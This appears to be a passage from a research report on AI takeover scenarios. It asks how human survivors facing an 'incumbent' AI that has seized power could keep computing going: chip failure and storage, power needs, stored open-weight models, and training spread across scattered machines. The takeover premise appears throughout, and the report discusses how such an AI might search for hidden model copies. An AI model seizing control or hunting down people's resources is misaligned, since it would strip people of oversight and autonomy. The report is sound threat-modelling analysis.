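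The best count of chips that engineers replaced comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) found that Delta lost 4 of its 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of its 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.4% and 0.8% a year. Two H100 failures are too few to rule out a true rate of 3% a year. Conditions at Delta also favored a low failure rate. The chips were busy about half the time, water cooling kept them at around 40°C, and engineers had weeded out many early failures before the count began.

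Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, has the worst record. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan for an average life of 2.8 years among its 18,688 graphics chips, and so assumes that 30% of chips fail each year. At that rate, 28 of 1,000 would be left after ten years. But Titan's first chips seem to have been unusually bad, since many failed early and replacements fitted in 2017 lasted longer. Chips also lasted longer in cooler positions. After six years, more than 90% of those nearest the cold air were still working, compared with a little over 60% of those in the warmest positions. Goedecke looks only at the best-cooled third of the cabinets, where more than 95% of the chips survived three years.

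### What remains of 1,000 chips

Survivors would also lose good chips to broken servers. In the Llama 3 log, 21 interruptions came from other server parts, such as network cards, drives, power supplies and ordinary processors. With about 2,000 servers in the job, that is 7% of servers a year. A group without spare parts loses eight working chips each time. A group that salvages parts from dead machines loses only the chips that fail themselves. The table treats every fault as permanent and holds the rates constant:

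| Working chips out of 1,000 | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 rate, no salvage | 500 | 250 | 60 |
| Llama 3 rate, with salvage | 720 | 520 | 280 |
| Delta's H100 rate, no salvage | 660 | 440 | 190 |
| Delta's H100 rate, with salvage | 960 | 920 | 850 |

At the Llama 3 failure rate, survivors should be able to salvage enough parts. About 60 chips fail in the first year, so survivors can move the working chips together and empty seven or eight servers. Those servers supply seven or eight of every part, and the group needs only about nine parts in total. At Delta's rate, few servers become free, so the group would have to give up some working chips to get parts.

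The 20-year column is the least reliable, because nobody has run AI accelerators for that long and old machines may fail faster. The French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its chips heavily for five or six years and then for lighter jobs for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

### What breaks first

Memory is the H100's weak point. Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on H100s as on A100s. Both chips can replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones, but the H100s had no more spare rows than the A100s despite having 2.4 times as much memory. Both of the H100s that Delta replaced had memory faults. Survivors couldn't repair such faults at a bench, because the manufacturer seals the memory into the same package as the processor.

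Most other parts are easier to replace. Fan bearings wear out and power-supply capacitors dry out with age, but a mechanic can often adapt parts from another machine. Network equipment is fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites monthly failure rates at Alibaba of 0.057% for the links between servers and switches and 0.051% for the switches, or under 1% a year for each. Water-cooling systems need pumps and clean coolant, and Jean Zay's operators expect theirs to last 20 years with maintenance.

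*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of what running a salvaged machine would be like. The team built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a chip from 2018 that now sells for about $60, and used it for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. In the other eight, five processors, two network cards and one V100 failed permanently. The team had tested the chips beforehand and discarded the bad ones, and it recommends keeping 10% more chips than the job needs.

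Software problems can also make a working chip unusable. An accelerator needs a driver, the program through which the computer controls it, and the driver has to work with both the chip and the operating system. Survivors would need stored copies of the driver and a compatible operating system, and nobody would fix the remaining bugs. Delta's engineers thought that newer Nvidia drivers had made their H100s more stable. At Meta, a fault in built-in software left some storage drives unable to save data.

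The hardest faults to find are those where a chip keeps running but produces wrong results. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by bad numbers to seven servers, and some searches took days. In one case, 32 of a model's two trillion weights had suddenly become enormous. A small group with less experience might keep training a corrupted model for weeks before noticing.

### Chips in storage

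Chips that are switched off avoid the heat of use and seem to keep well. *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, by Smith, Lange and colleagues, reports tests on 56 batches of Texas Instruments chips that had spent 10 to 21 years in warehouses below 30°C and 80% humidity. The tests found no sign of a fault that would stop the chips working. These were simple chips in sealed packaging, so the result may not hold for accelerators, which have stacked memory and thousands of solder joints, or for chips stored somewhere damper, such as a cellar. Flash drives can lose their contents after some years without power, so the software needs copies on other media.

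A group with more chips than it can power should therefore keep the rest in storage. If it runs 100 chips and loses 6% of them a year, it uses up only 120 spares in 20 years.

### Electricity and cooling

A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 draws about 0.6 kilowatts, and an open window can keep the room cool enough. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, of which the H100s use 5.6 and the processors, fans and network cards use the rest. Cooling the room might take another 30%. The table is based on 400-watt solar panels that average 15% of their rated output over the year, a generator that burns 0.3 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, and a water turbine with a 20-metre drop and 70% efficiency.

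| | One RTX 4090 | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, including cooling | 0.6 kW | 26 kW | 1,600 kW |
| Solar panels | 10 | 430 | 27,000 |
| Diesel per year | 1,600 litres | 68,000 litres | 4.2 million litres |
| Water through the turbine | 4 litres a second | 190 litres a second | 12,000 litres a second |

A farm could power the gaming PC by any of these means. Sixteen H100s would need roughly 900 square metres of solar panels, and running them through a 14-hour night would take as much battery capacity as five or six electric cars. The group could do without batteries by saving its progress and stopping at sunset, but the work would take several times as long. Running the H100s on diesel instead would take about two road tankers a year, which is possible at first, but stored diesel goes off within a few years.

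A thousand H100s need a power station. Small hydroelectric plants produce up to about 10,000 kilowatts, enough for 6,000 H100s, and can run for decades on spare parts that a good workshop can make. They would probably be the best choice for survivors, but there are a limited number of them and their locations are well known.

Older chips need more power for the same work. On paper, the 128 V100s match 16 H100s, but the V100 cards alone draw about 38 kilowatts, compared with 11 for the H100s. Poor cooling slows chips down before it damages them. In Meta's data centre, midday heat changed the training speed by 1 or 2%.

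### Why new accelerators are so hard to make

To make an H100, suppliers first refine silicon until no more than about one atom in a billion is an impurity, then grow it into crystals and slice them into thin discs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, builds up layers of circuits on the discs in hundreds of steps over about three months. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Two Korean companies and one American company make the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor.

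Barnett points to the same concentration in *The Closing Window*, and adds that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Research on extreme ultraviolet printing began in the 1980s, and factories first used it for mass production around 2019. Survivors would already know that it works, but China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, still took about two decades from its founding in 2000 to reach the 7-nanometre generation, even with foreign machines, thousands of engineers and a trading economy.

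One intact chip factory wouldn't keep survivors supplied for long. It would need special gases, spare parts and light-sensitive chemicals that keep for only months, and most of these come from other countries. The incumbent would probably want the factory too. Survivors could keep making accelerators only if they still controlled much of the world's industry.

### Older and simpler chips

Older chipmaking processes are easier, and many more factories use them. The table shows how much slower their chips are. Processes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means finer circuits. The speeds of the last three chips are for more precise arithmetic than AI needs, so the table somewhat understates how fast they would be for AI.

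| Process | Example | Speed (FLOP/s) | Chips to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 3 |
| 12 nm | Nvidia V100 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 8 |
| 28 nm | Nvidia K20X, used in Titan | 4 × 10^12 | 250 |
| 90 nm | Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX, 2006 | 3.5 × 10^11 | about 3,000 |
| 800 nm | Intel Pentium, 1993 | 6 × 10^7 | about 16 million |

TSMC made the first two without extreme ultraviolet light, so losing ASML's newest machines would set survivors back by a factor of three to eight rather than thousands. But those chips still need high-bandwidth memory and very advanced factories. A region that kept its industry could more realistically aim for the 28-nanometre generation, and a good design made with that process could perform much better than the K20X. Google's first TPU, from 2015, used it and reached about a twentieth of an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, though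 it could only run models, not train them.

Below that level, home-made chips are almost useless for AI. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made working chips in a garage. Each had about 100 transistors, the tiny switches that make up circuits, compared with 80 billion in an H100. People who had lost their industry would do far better to search abandoned offices for graphics cards.

### How long the stock lasts

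Without a chip industry, survivors' stock of working chips would shrink. At the Llama 3 failure rate, it would halve about every five years without salvage and every eleven with it. A careful group with spares, steady power and good cooling could probably get 10 to 20 years of useful work from its chips. Dry storage might extend that to 30, though Texas Instruments' oldest samples were only 21 years old.

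Waiting for better methods would be a poor plan for most groups. The earlier estimate was that 50 isolated researchers would improve efficiency by 0.5 to 5% a year. If their chips failed at the Llama 3 rate, they would lose computing power faster than their discoveries could make up for it. At Delta's rate, their gains might slightly exceed their losses.

A shrinking stock also limits the total computing survivors can do. At the Llama 3 failure rate, with salvage, 1,000 H100s in constant use would provide about 15,000 chip-years of work before the last one failed. Even at top speed, that is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as xAI used to train Grok 4.

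## What would stored open-weight models give survivors?

Survivors with a copy of a released model could skip most of the computing that went into it. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. A thousand H100 GPUs at top speed would need 67 days to do this training, and a hundred would need almost two years. Copying the finished weights from one disk to another takes a few hours at most.

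### What a release contains and what it runs on

A release consists mainly of large files of numbers, called weights. A few small files come with them, including a description of the network's layers and the table for splitting text into tokens. When Moonshot AI released the larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also included a technical report, code for passing data between the chips that share the model, and tools for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists the contents.

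The size of the files depends on how many weights the model has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights:

at 16 bits each: 2.8 × 10^12 × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes

at 4 bits each: 2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The published 4-bit version takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. Barnett puts the top open models at around 1 terabyte. A portable drive that fits in a shirt pocket can hold 2 terabytes.

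To run the model, the group also needs that much memory in its computers. Twenty H100s can barely hold Kimi K3, so a group would want three servers of eight, which draw about 30 kilowatts before cooling. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s would also have enough memory. Smaller models need much less. The blog Alpha Insights reports that Alex Cheema ran all of Kimi K2.5 on two Mac Studio desktops at 24 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone types. Together, the two machines cost roughly $20,000 and draw less than a kilowatt.

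| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 terabytes | 24 H100s |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | about 0.6 terabytes | 16 H100s or two Mac Studios |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | about 0.6 terabytes | 16 H100s or two Mac Studios |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | about 15 gigabytes | one RTX 4090 |

The last three sizes are calculated from the number of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it is the same size.

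### How far open models lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured its lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so 64 days before Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

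Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025, as Bogaart and colleagues note, but it has shortened over the longer run. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) examines how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, while Kimi K2.6 took less than five months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, an early leader among agents.

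Some indexes show almost no gap between open and closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports an October ranking that gave the model 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are, partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 higher than Claude Fable 5 and still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

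Models that fit on a single gaming card lag further behind. In 2025 Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090, the successor to the RTX 4090, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag might be longer in real use, again because developers tune small models for the tests.

These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. An incumbent would probably start as one of those, so survivors' models would be further behind it than the public figures show. The gap would then widen, because the incumbent could keep improving while the stored models stayed the same. But if companies are still publishing weights at the time of the takeover, survivors could have models much stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro and only months behind the last public systems.

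### How many copies exist

People have downloaded Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 2.44 million times and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million times. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the autumn report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The site also hosts more than 170,000 models that others have made from Alibaba's Qwen series.

Download counts overstate the number of surviving copies, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and people delete models they no longer use. Most downloads are also of models too small to help much with research. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's summer report, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%.

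Still, if only one in a thousand downloads of Nemotron left a lasting copy on a separate disk, there would be more than 2,400 such copies. The largest models have fewer private owners, but companies that run open models for customers keep copies on many servers. One of these companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Survivors also wouldn't depend on any one developer. Six weeks before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open model on one index came from Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*).

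### A staff of assistants

A stored model would be useful on the first day because it can write and debug code, explain a research paper, translate a manual, or help someone repair a generator. For a group that has lost most of its specialists, this may matter more than any help with AI research.

The group could also run many copies at once. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, so each token takes about 6.4 × 10^10 operations. If 16 H100s ran at a tenth of their top speed, they would produce

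16 × 10^14 ÷ (6.4 × 10^10) = 25,000 tokens a second

That is enough for 500 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, so long tasks would probably reduce the number to about a hundred. With two servers, fifty survivors could then have two assistants each, working around the clock.

### Further training

Survivors could also improve a stored model instead of starting from random weights. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, this way from DeepSeek-V3. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported that turning it into R1 took another 147,000, about 5% as many, worth about $294,000 at rental prices. With 200 similar chips, a group could turn V3 into R1 in a month, while training both from the start would take about 20 months.

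That percentage is rising, though. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. The score on the company's own test of long programming tasks rose from 56% to 61%. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* doesn't give the cost of this training. Someone had to build the practice tasks and the programs that grade them, and survivors would have to do the same for any skill they wanted to add.

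Memory is another obstacle. Ordinary training keeps several numbers for each weight, such as its current value and running averages of past adjustments, which together take about 16 bytes. Training Kimi K3 this way would take 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s, while running it takes 20 H100s. A method called LoRA needs little more memory than running the model, because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra ones. It works better for adjusting a model's behaviour than for teaching it large amounts of new knowledge. A group with 50 H100s could therefore run the best open model and adapt it, but could fully retrain only a smaller one.

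### Distillation

Training a small model on a larger one's answers can take even less computation. Researchers at Stanford University and several other institutions took Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 33 billion weights, and trained it on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from a stronger model. Training the first version, s1, took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. For the second, s1.1, they used DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same questions.

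Epoch AI lists the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions where guessing scores about 25%. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47%, s1 59.6% and s1.1 63.6%. DeepSeek's distilled version of the same model scored 62%, although DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples.

A thousand examples can't contain much science, so the small model must have learned most of it in earlier training. The examples taught it to reason at length before answering. The low price therefore depends on starting from a model that someone else has trained using more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored about 71% on the same test, higher than any of the models trained on its outputs.

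Distilling into an empty network is a much bigger job, because the teacher model has to generate nearly all of the student's training text. At 25,000 tokens a second, 16 H100s would take almost 13 years to generate 10 trillion tokens, the amount used in the earlier training example. A thousand H100s would take about two and a half months. Survivors who had lost access to the web could produce training text this way, but it would contain only what the teacher had learned, including its mistakes.

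### What developers keep to themselves

Few developers publish the text they trained on. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody outside Moonshot AI could reproduce the model from scratch, because the company described how it collected the training data but did not release it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

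A Swiss public consortium, unusually, published the training data and code for its model, Apertus, as well as the weights. Survivors who wanted to learn how to train a large model might find this release more useful than a stronger model published without its data and code. Apertus is well behind the best open models, so repeating its training exactly would give survivors a weaker model than the ones they could download.

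The weights also reveal little about how the model was trained. They contain the result of training but not the failed attempts, the order of the steps or the reasons for each choice. A group could study Kimi K3 for years without learning how to make a model twice as capable.

### How much AI research can they do?

The best open models are close to the best closed ones at software work. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, according to 凤凰网. Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, and the leading model solved 74%.

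The gap is much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models in the comparison scored below 10%. Flash models are DeepSeek's small, cheap models, so the result may understate what a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro could do. Even so, the scores are a reason not to assume that a model that programs well can also do research well.

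Task length also matters. METR measures it by how long a task takes a skilled person. By Mozilla's reading of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at tasks of about 12 hours, and open models can handle tasks of any given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. Twelve hours is enough for a single experiment or a substantial piece of code, but planning a year of research on scarce chips is a much longer task.

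Two of Moonshot AI's own demonstrations resemble work that survivors would need a model to do. In one, Kimi K2.6 spent more than 12 hours rewriting the program that runs a small language model so that it would work well on a Mac. In 14 rounds of changes, it raised the speed from about 15 tokens a second to 193, about 20% faster than a popular program for the same job. Survivors with a mixture of old machines would need to adapt a lot of software to their hardware in this way. In the other, Kimi K3.1 Pro trained a simulated human body to walk. It ran experiments, diagnosed failures and changed its approach when one idea stopped working. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. This is real experimental work, though the company chose both examples and walking simulations are a well-studied problem.

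None of this shows that an open model could invent a better training method and build its own successor without people, but it might help people do so. At the earlier figure of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average 8-point gap of early 2026 amounts to a factor of two. Very roughly, then, an open model might only double productivity where Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain.

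On the earlier estimates, doubling the effort of 50 isolated researchers would increase their progress from 0.5–5% a year to 1–7%. The gain could be lower, because the assistants would use chips that the group also needs for experiments, and the engineers' figure is probably an overestimate. It could be far higher with a later model. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress in methods without a large training run. If developers release such a model before the takeover, a group with a few servers could use it to do research as well as to provide a starting point for the rival AI.

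### How long the files last

Stored weights can be lost as the media holding them degrade. Flash memory, used in solid-state drives and USB sticks, holds data as trapped electric charge that slowly leaks away, faster in heat. The industry standard requires a consumer solid-state drive at the end of its rated life to keep data for only one year without power at 30°C. A new drive written to once should keep data much longer, perhaps ten years.

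The magnetic data on a hard disk lasts for decades, but the moving parts are less reliable. About 1 to 2% of the disks in large data centres fail each year, and a disk that has sat on a shelf for ten years may not start.

| Medium | Likely life in storage | Sensible time between copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drive | 1 to 10 years | 1 to 2 years | Charge leaks, faster in heat |
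| Hard disk | 5 to 15 years | 3 to 5 years | Bearings and heads stick |
| Magnetic tape | up to 30 years | 10 to 15 years | Needs a working tape drive |
| Archival optical disc | 50 years or more | 20 to 30 years | Holds only 100 gigabytes |

The lifespans in the table are rough and assume cool, dry storage. Tape is the usual choice for big archives. One modern cartridge holds 18 terabytes, enough for 11 copies of Kimi K3. But few homes or offices have a tape drive, and new drives can read only cartridges from the last generation or two. Archival optical discs have a mineral recording layer instead of a dye. Their makers say they will last for centuries, but nobody has been able to check this. Kimi K3 would fill 16 of these discs.

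Having several copies matters more than choosing the best medium. Suppose a group keeps three hard disks, checks them once a year and replaces any that have failed. If each disk has a 5% chance of failing between checks, the chance of losing all three in the same year is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 8,000

Over 30 years, the total risk is about 0.4%. This assumes the disks fail independently, so they should be kept in different buildings. Having three copies also makes it possible to repair a damaged file by comparing them and using the version that two share.

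Maintaining a stored model would take only a laptop, a few spare disks and a day or two of work each year. Survivors who did this could keep the model for longer than they could expect to keep their chips working, which is 10 to 20 years. Without that maintenance, they might with luck still find a readable disk after 10 years, but they couldn't count on finding one after 30.

### Why nobody can be sure of deleting a model

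Barnett writes that if governments agreed to destroy a dangerous model, they couldn't prove to one another that they had done so, even if they deleted every copy. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Weights are software, so anyone with access can copy them and leave the original in place. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers run all or parts of the model on different chips at once and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, throughout the run.

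Even if a company keeps a model private and has logs that nobody can alter, a thief might reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer's own staff would find this easier than an outsider. Inspectors might also arrive after somebody had already taken a copy. If the company shares the weights with even a limited group, Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to check that nobody has copied them further. Once the weights are public, he thinks it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a model that fits on a small, unmonitored cluster.

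An incumbent AI searching for stored models would have an easier task in one respect, since it would only have to convince itself, not a suspicious rival government, that it had found every copy. It could search every computer connected to a network and check Hugging Face's records for who had downloaded Kimi K3. But an unplugged disk in a drawer uses no power, gives off no heat and sends no signals. If its owner copied the files from a friend, no download record would identify the owner either.

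Even a very thorough search would probably miss something. If 2,000 disks are offline and the incumbent has a 99.9% chance of finding each one, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.999^2,000 = 86%

With a 99.99% chance of finding each disk, it is still 18%. The search would also have to continue, because any surviving copy can be copied again.

The machines needed to run a stored model are easier for an incumbent to find than the copy itself, but harder to find than the machines needed for training. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators to train but only a few to run. To stop survivors from using stored models, an incumbent would therefore have to find single servers and, for the smaller models, individual gaming PCs.

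## Can scattered machines train one large model together?

Survivors who wanted to train a new model would probably find their chips spread over several towns or countries. Machines in different places can train a single model over the internet, so survivors might not have to bring the chips together. The largest model trained this way so far, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), has 72 billion weights and scores about as well as a leading open model from 2023.

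### Why training usually happens in one building

Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the next batch of text. Each group works out how every weight should change. The groups then average their proposed changes before starting the next step, so that the copies stay identical. A large run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, and at each one every group must wait for the slowest. If the model is too big for one chip, the chips must exchange even more data within each step.

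Data centres use special networks to train one model across many machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes a second for links between servers. A good internet connection carries hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed for a home. Suppose that each machine has such a connection and that the model has 70 billion weights, with a 32-bit number for each weight's change. Each machine has to send and receive the full set:

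7 × 10^10 weights × 32 bits × 2 = 4.5 × 10^12 bits

4.5 × 10^12 bits ÷ (6 × 10^7 bits per second) = 75,000 seconds, or 21 hours

A hundred H100s at 40% of their top speed could do the arithmetic for a step of 8 million tokens in about a minute and a half, but would then be idle for most of a day during the exchange. At 20 tokens per weight, the model needs 175,000 such steps, so the exchanges alone would take more than 400 years. Each exchange takes 11 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second.

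### Exchanging a summary every few hundred steps

In 2023, Google researchers published a way round this called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the difference summarises what it has learned. The sites average these differences, update the shared model with the average and some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the updated model. If they exchange differences every 500 steps, the traffic falls by a factor of 500, and the 21 hours in the example become an average of two and a half minutes per step. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors achieved this reduction with only a small loss of quality.

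Training this way probably makes the model somewhat worse, because the sites' copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them doesn't give the same result as training one model on all the text. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for exchanges every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher the model's prediction error was than with ordinary training on the same amount of text.

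| Weights | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Splitting the training harms larger models less, and with two sites the largest ones did slightly better than with ordinary training. Adding more sites makes the results worse, and even small percentage increases in error matter because error falls so slowly as computing grows. Epoch AI calculates from the same data that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the same result would take six times as much computing, though nobody has tested anything close to that many. A few large sites would therefore be better than many small ones.

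Even with DiLoCo, a big data centre needs a faster link than a home connection. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a model with 405 billion weights needed links of 127 gigabits a second to keep the chips busy half the time. DiLoCo with exchanges every 300 steps needed 0.7 gigabits a second, more than ten times a typical home upload speed. But the simulations assumed that a step takes 26 seconds, which requires thousands of chips. A site with fewer chips takes longer over each step, so a slower link is enough.

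### When a site drops out

In the original DiLoCo, the sites still wait for one another at each exchange, so one broken site can stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait. A central program running on ordinary processors collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result while every site keeps training.

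The Google team tested this with eight groups of chips and simulated breakdowns. The harshest test simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds. The new method kept the chips doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Both methods produced equally good models with 5 billion weights. Without failures, the new method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

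It also worked with two generations of Google's chips in the same run, which is encouraging for survivors who would have to combine different salvaged machines. But the central program had to wait briefly for slower groups. When it didn't, the average score on text tests fell from 55 to 51, and the score on image tests fell much further. The chips that failed in the simulation also came back after a while, and most of the survivors' dead chips wouldn't. The method would therefore keep training running when chips failed, but the survivors would still have fewer chips over time.

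### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. An average of 17 sites contributed at a time, and never more than 20. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200s, so these were servers rather than gaming PCs. Participants came and went freely, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

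The table compares the result with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. (LLM360's K2 has nothing to do with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.)

| Model | Where it trained | Weights | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | up to 14 sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 33% |
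| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24% |
| Covenant-72B | up to 20 sites | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67% |
| LLM360 K2 | one cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 66% |
| Llama 2 70B | one cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 66% |

Covenant-72B scored lower than both cluster-trained models on two common-sense tests, by up to 5 percentage points. It probably also had better training text than Llama 2, which came out in 2023, so the scattered training may have made it somewhat worse even though their scores are similar. Still, the loss can't be very large, and a year or two earlier nobody had come close to training such a model over the internet.

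Each site trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged compressed summaries with the others. It sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 weights, rounded each to 2 bits, and saved what it had left out for later rounds. This made the summaries 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500, so the chips were computing about 94% of the time.

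Those figures are inconsistent. Each change also needs 12 bits to record its position, which brings a summary to about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 110 megabits a second takes more than two minutes, and downloading the other 19 summaries at 500 megabits a second takes another ten minutes. Either the links were faster than stated or the exchanges were slower. At the stated speeds, the chips would have been busy only about 60% of the time, which is much less impressive but still usable. Chips half as fast would have been busy about 75% of the time.

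For survivors, the small size of the Covenant-72B run is more discouraging than its efficiency. Training Kimi K2.5 took 12 times as much computation, and training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much. Survivors with a copy of Kimi K2.5 on disk would already have a much better model than any trained over the internet so far.

### Fitting the model into memory

With DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 12 bytes for each weight during training. The earlier figure of 16 includes a more precise copy of the weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs at least 840 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for at most 2 billion weights.

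One solution is to split the model between machines. Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis, trained Pluralis-8B this way in May and June 2026. They cut the model, which has 8.6 billion weights, into seven stages of a few layers each, and each machine held one stage. Each stage sent its output to the next over the internet, and machines with the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps. A stage's output is normally far too big to send this way, so the team redesigned the model to let the output be compressed a hundredfold.

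The run took 40 days and 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Outsiders supplied 330 machines in total and about 60 at any time, mostly with gaming cards, and Pluralis added a few dozen of its own. The machines running at any one time had a combined rated speed of about 40 H100s, and they processed 63% as much text as an H100 cluster with that rated speed would have. The model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in a single cluster. But the comparison model had the same compression built in, so the test couldn't measure any harm from the compression. The machines were also better equipped than typical home computers, since half had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory and the typical download speed was 700 megabits a second.

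MegaTrain gets round the memory limit on a single machine by keeping the whole model in the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the accelerator's memory and usually far larger. The server sends the model to the accelerator one layer at a time, loading the next layer while the accelerator works on the current one. The server's main processor updates the weights. Yuan and colleagues used this method to train a model with 120 billion weights on one H200 accelerator, in a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

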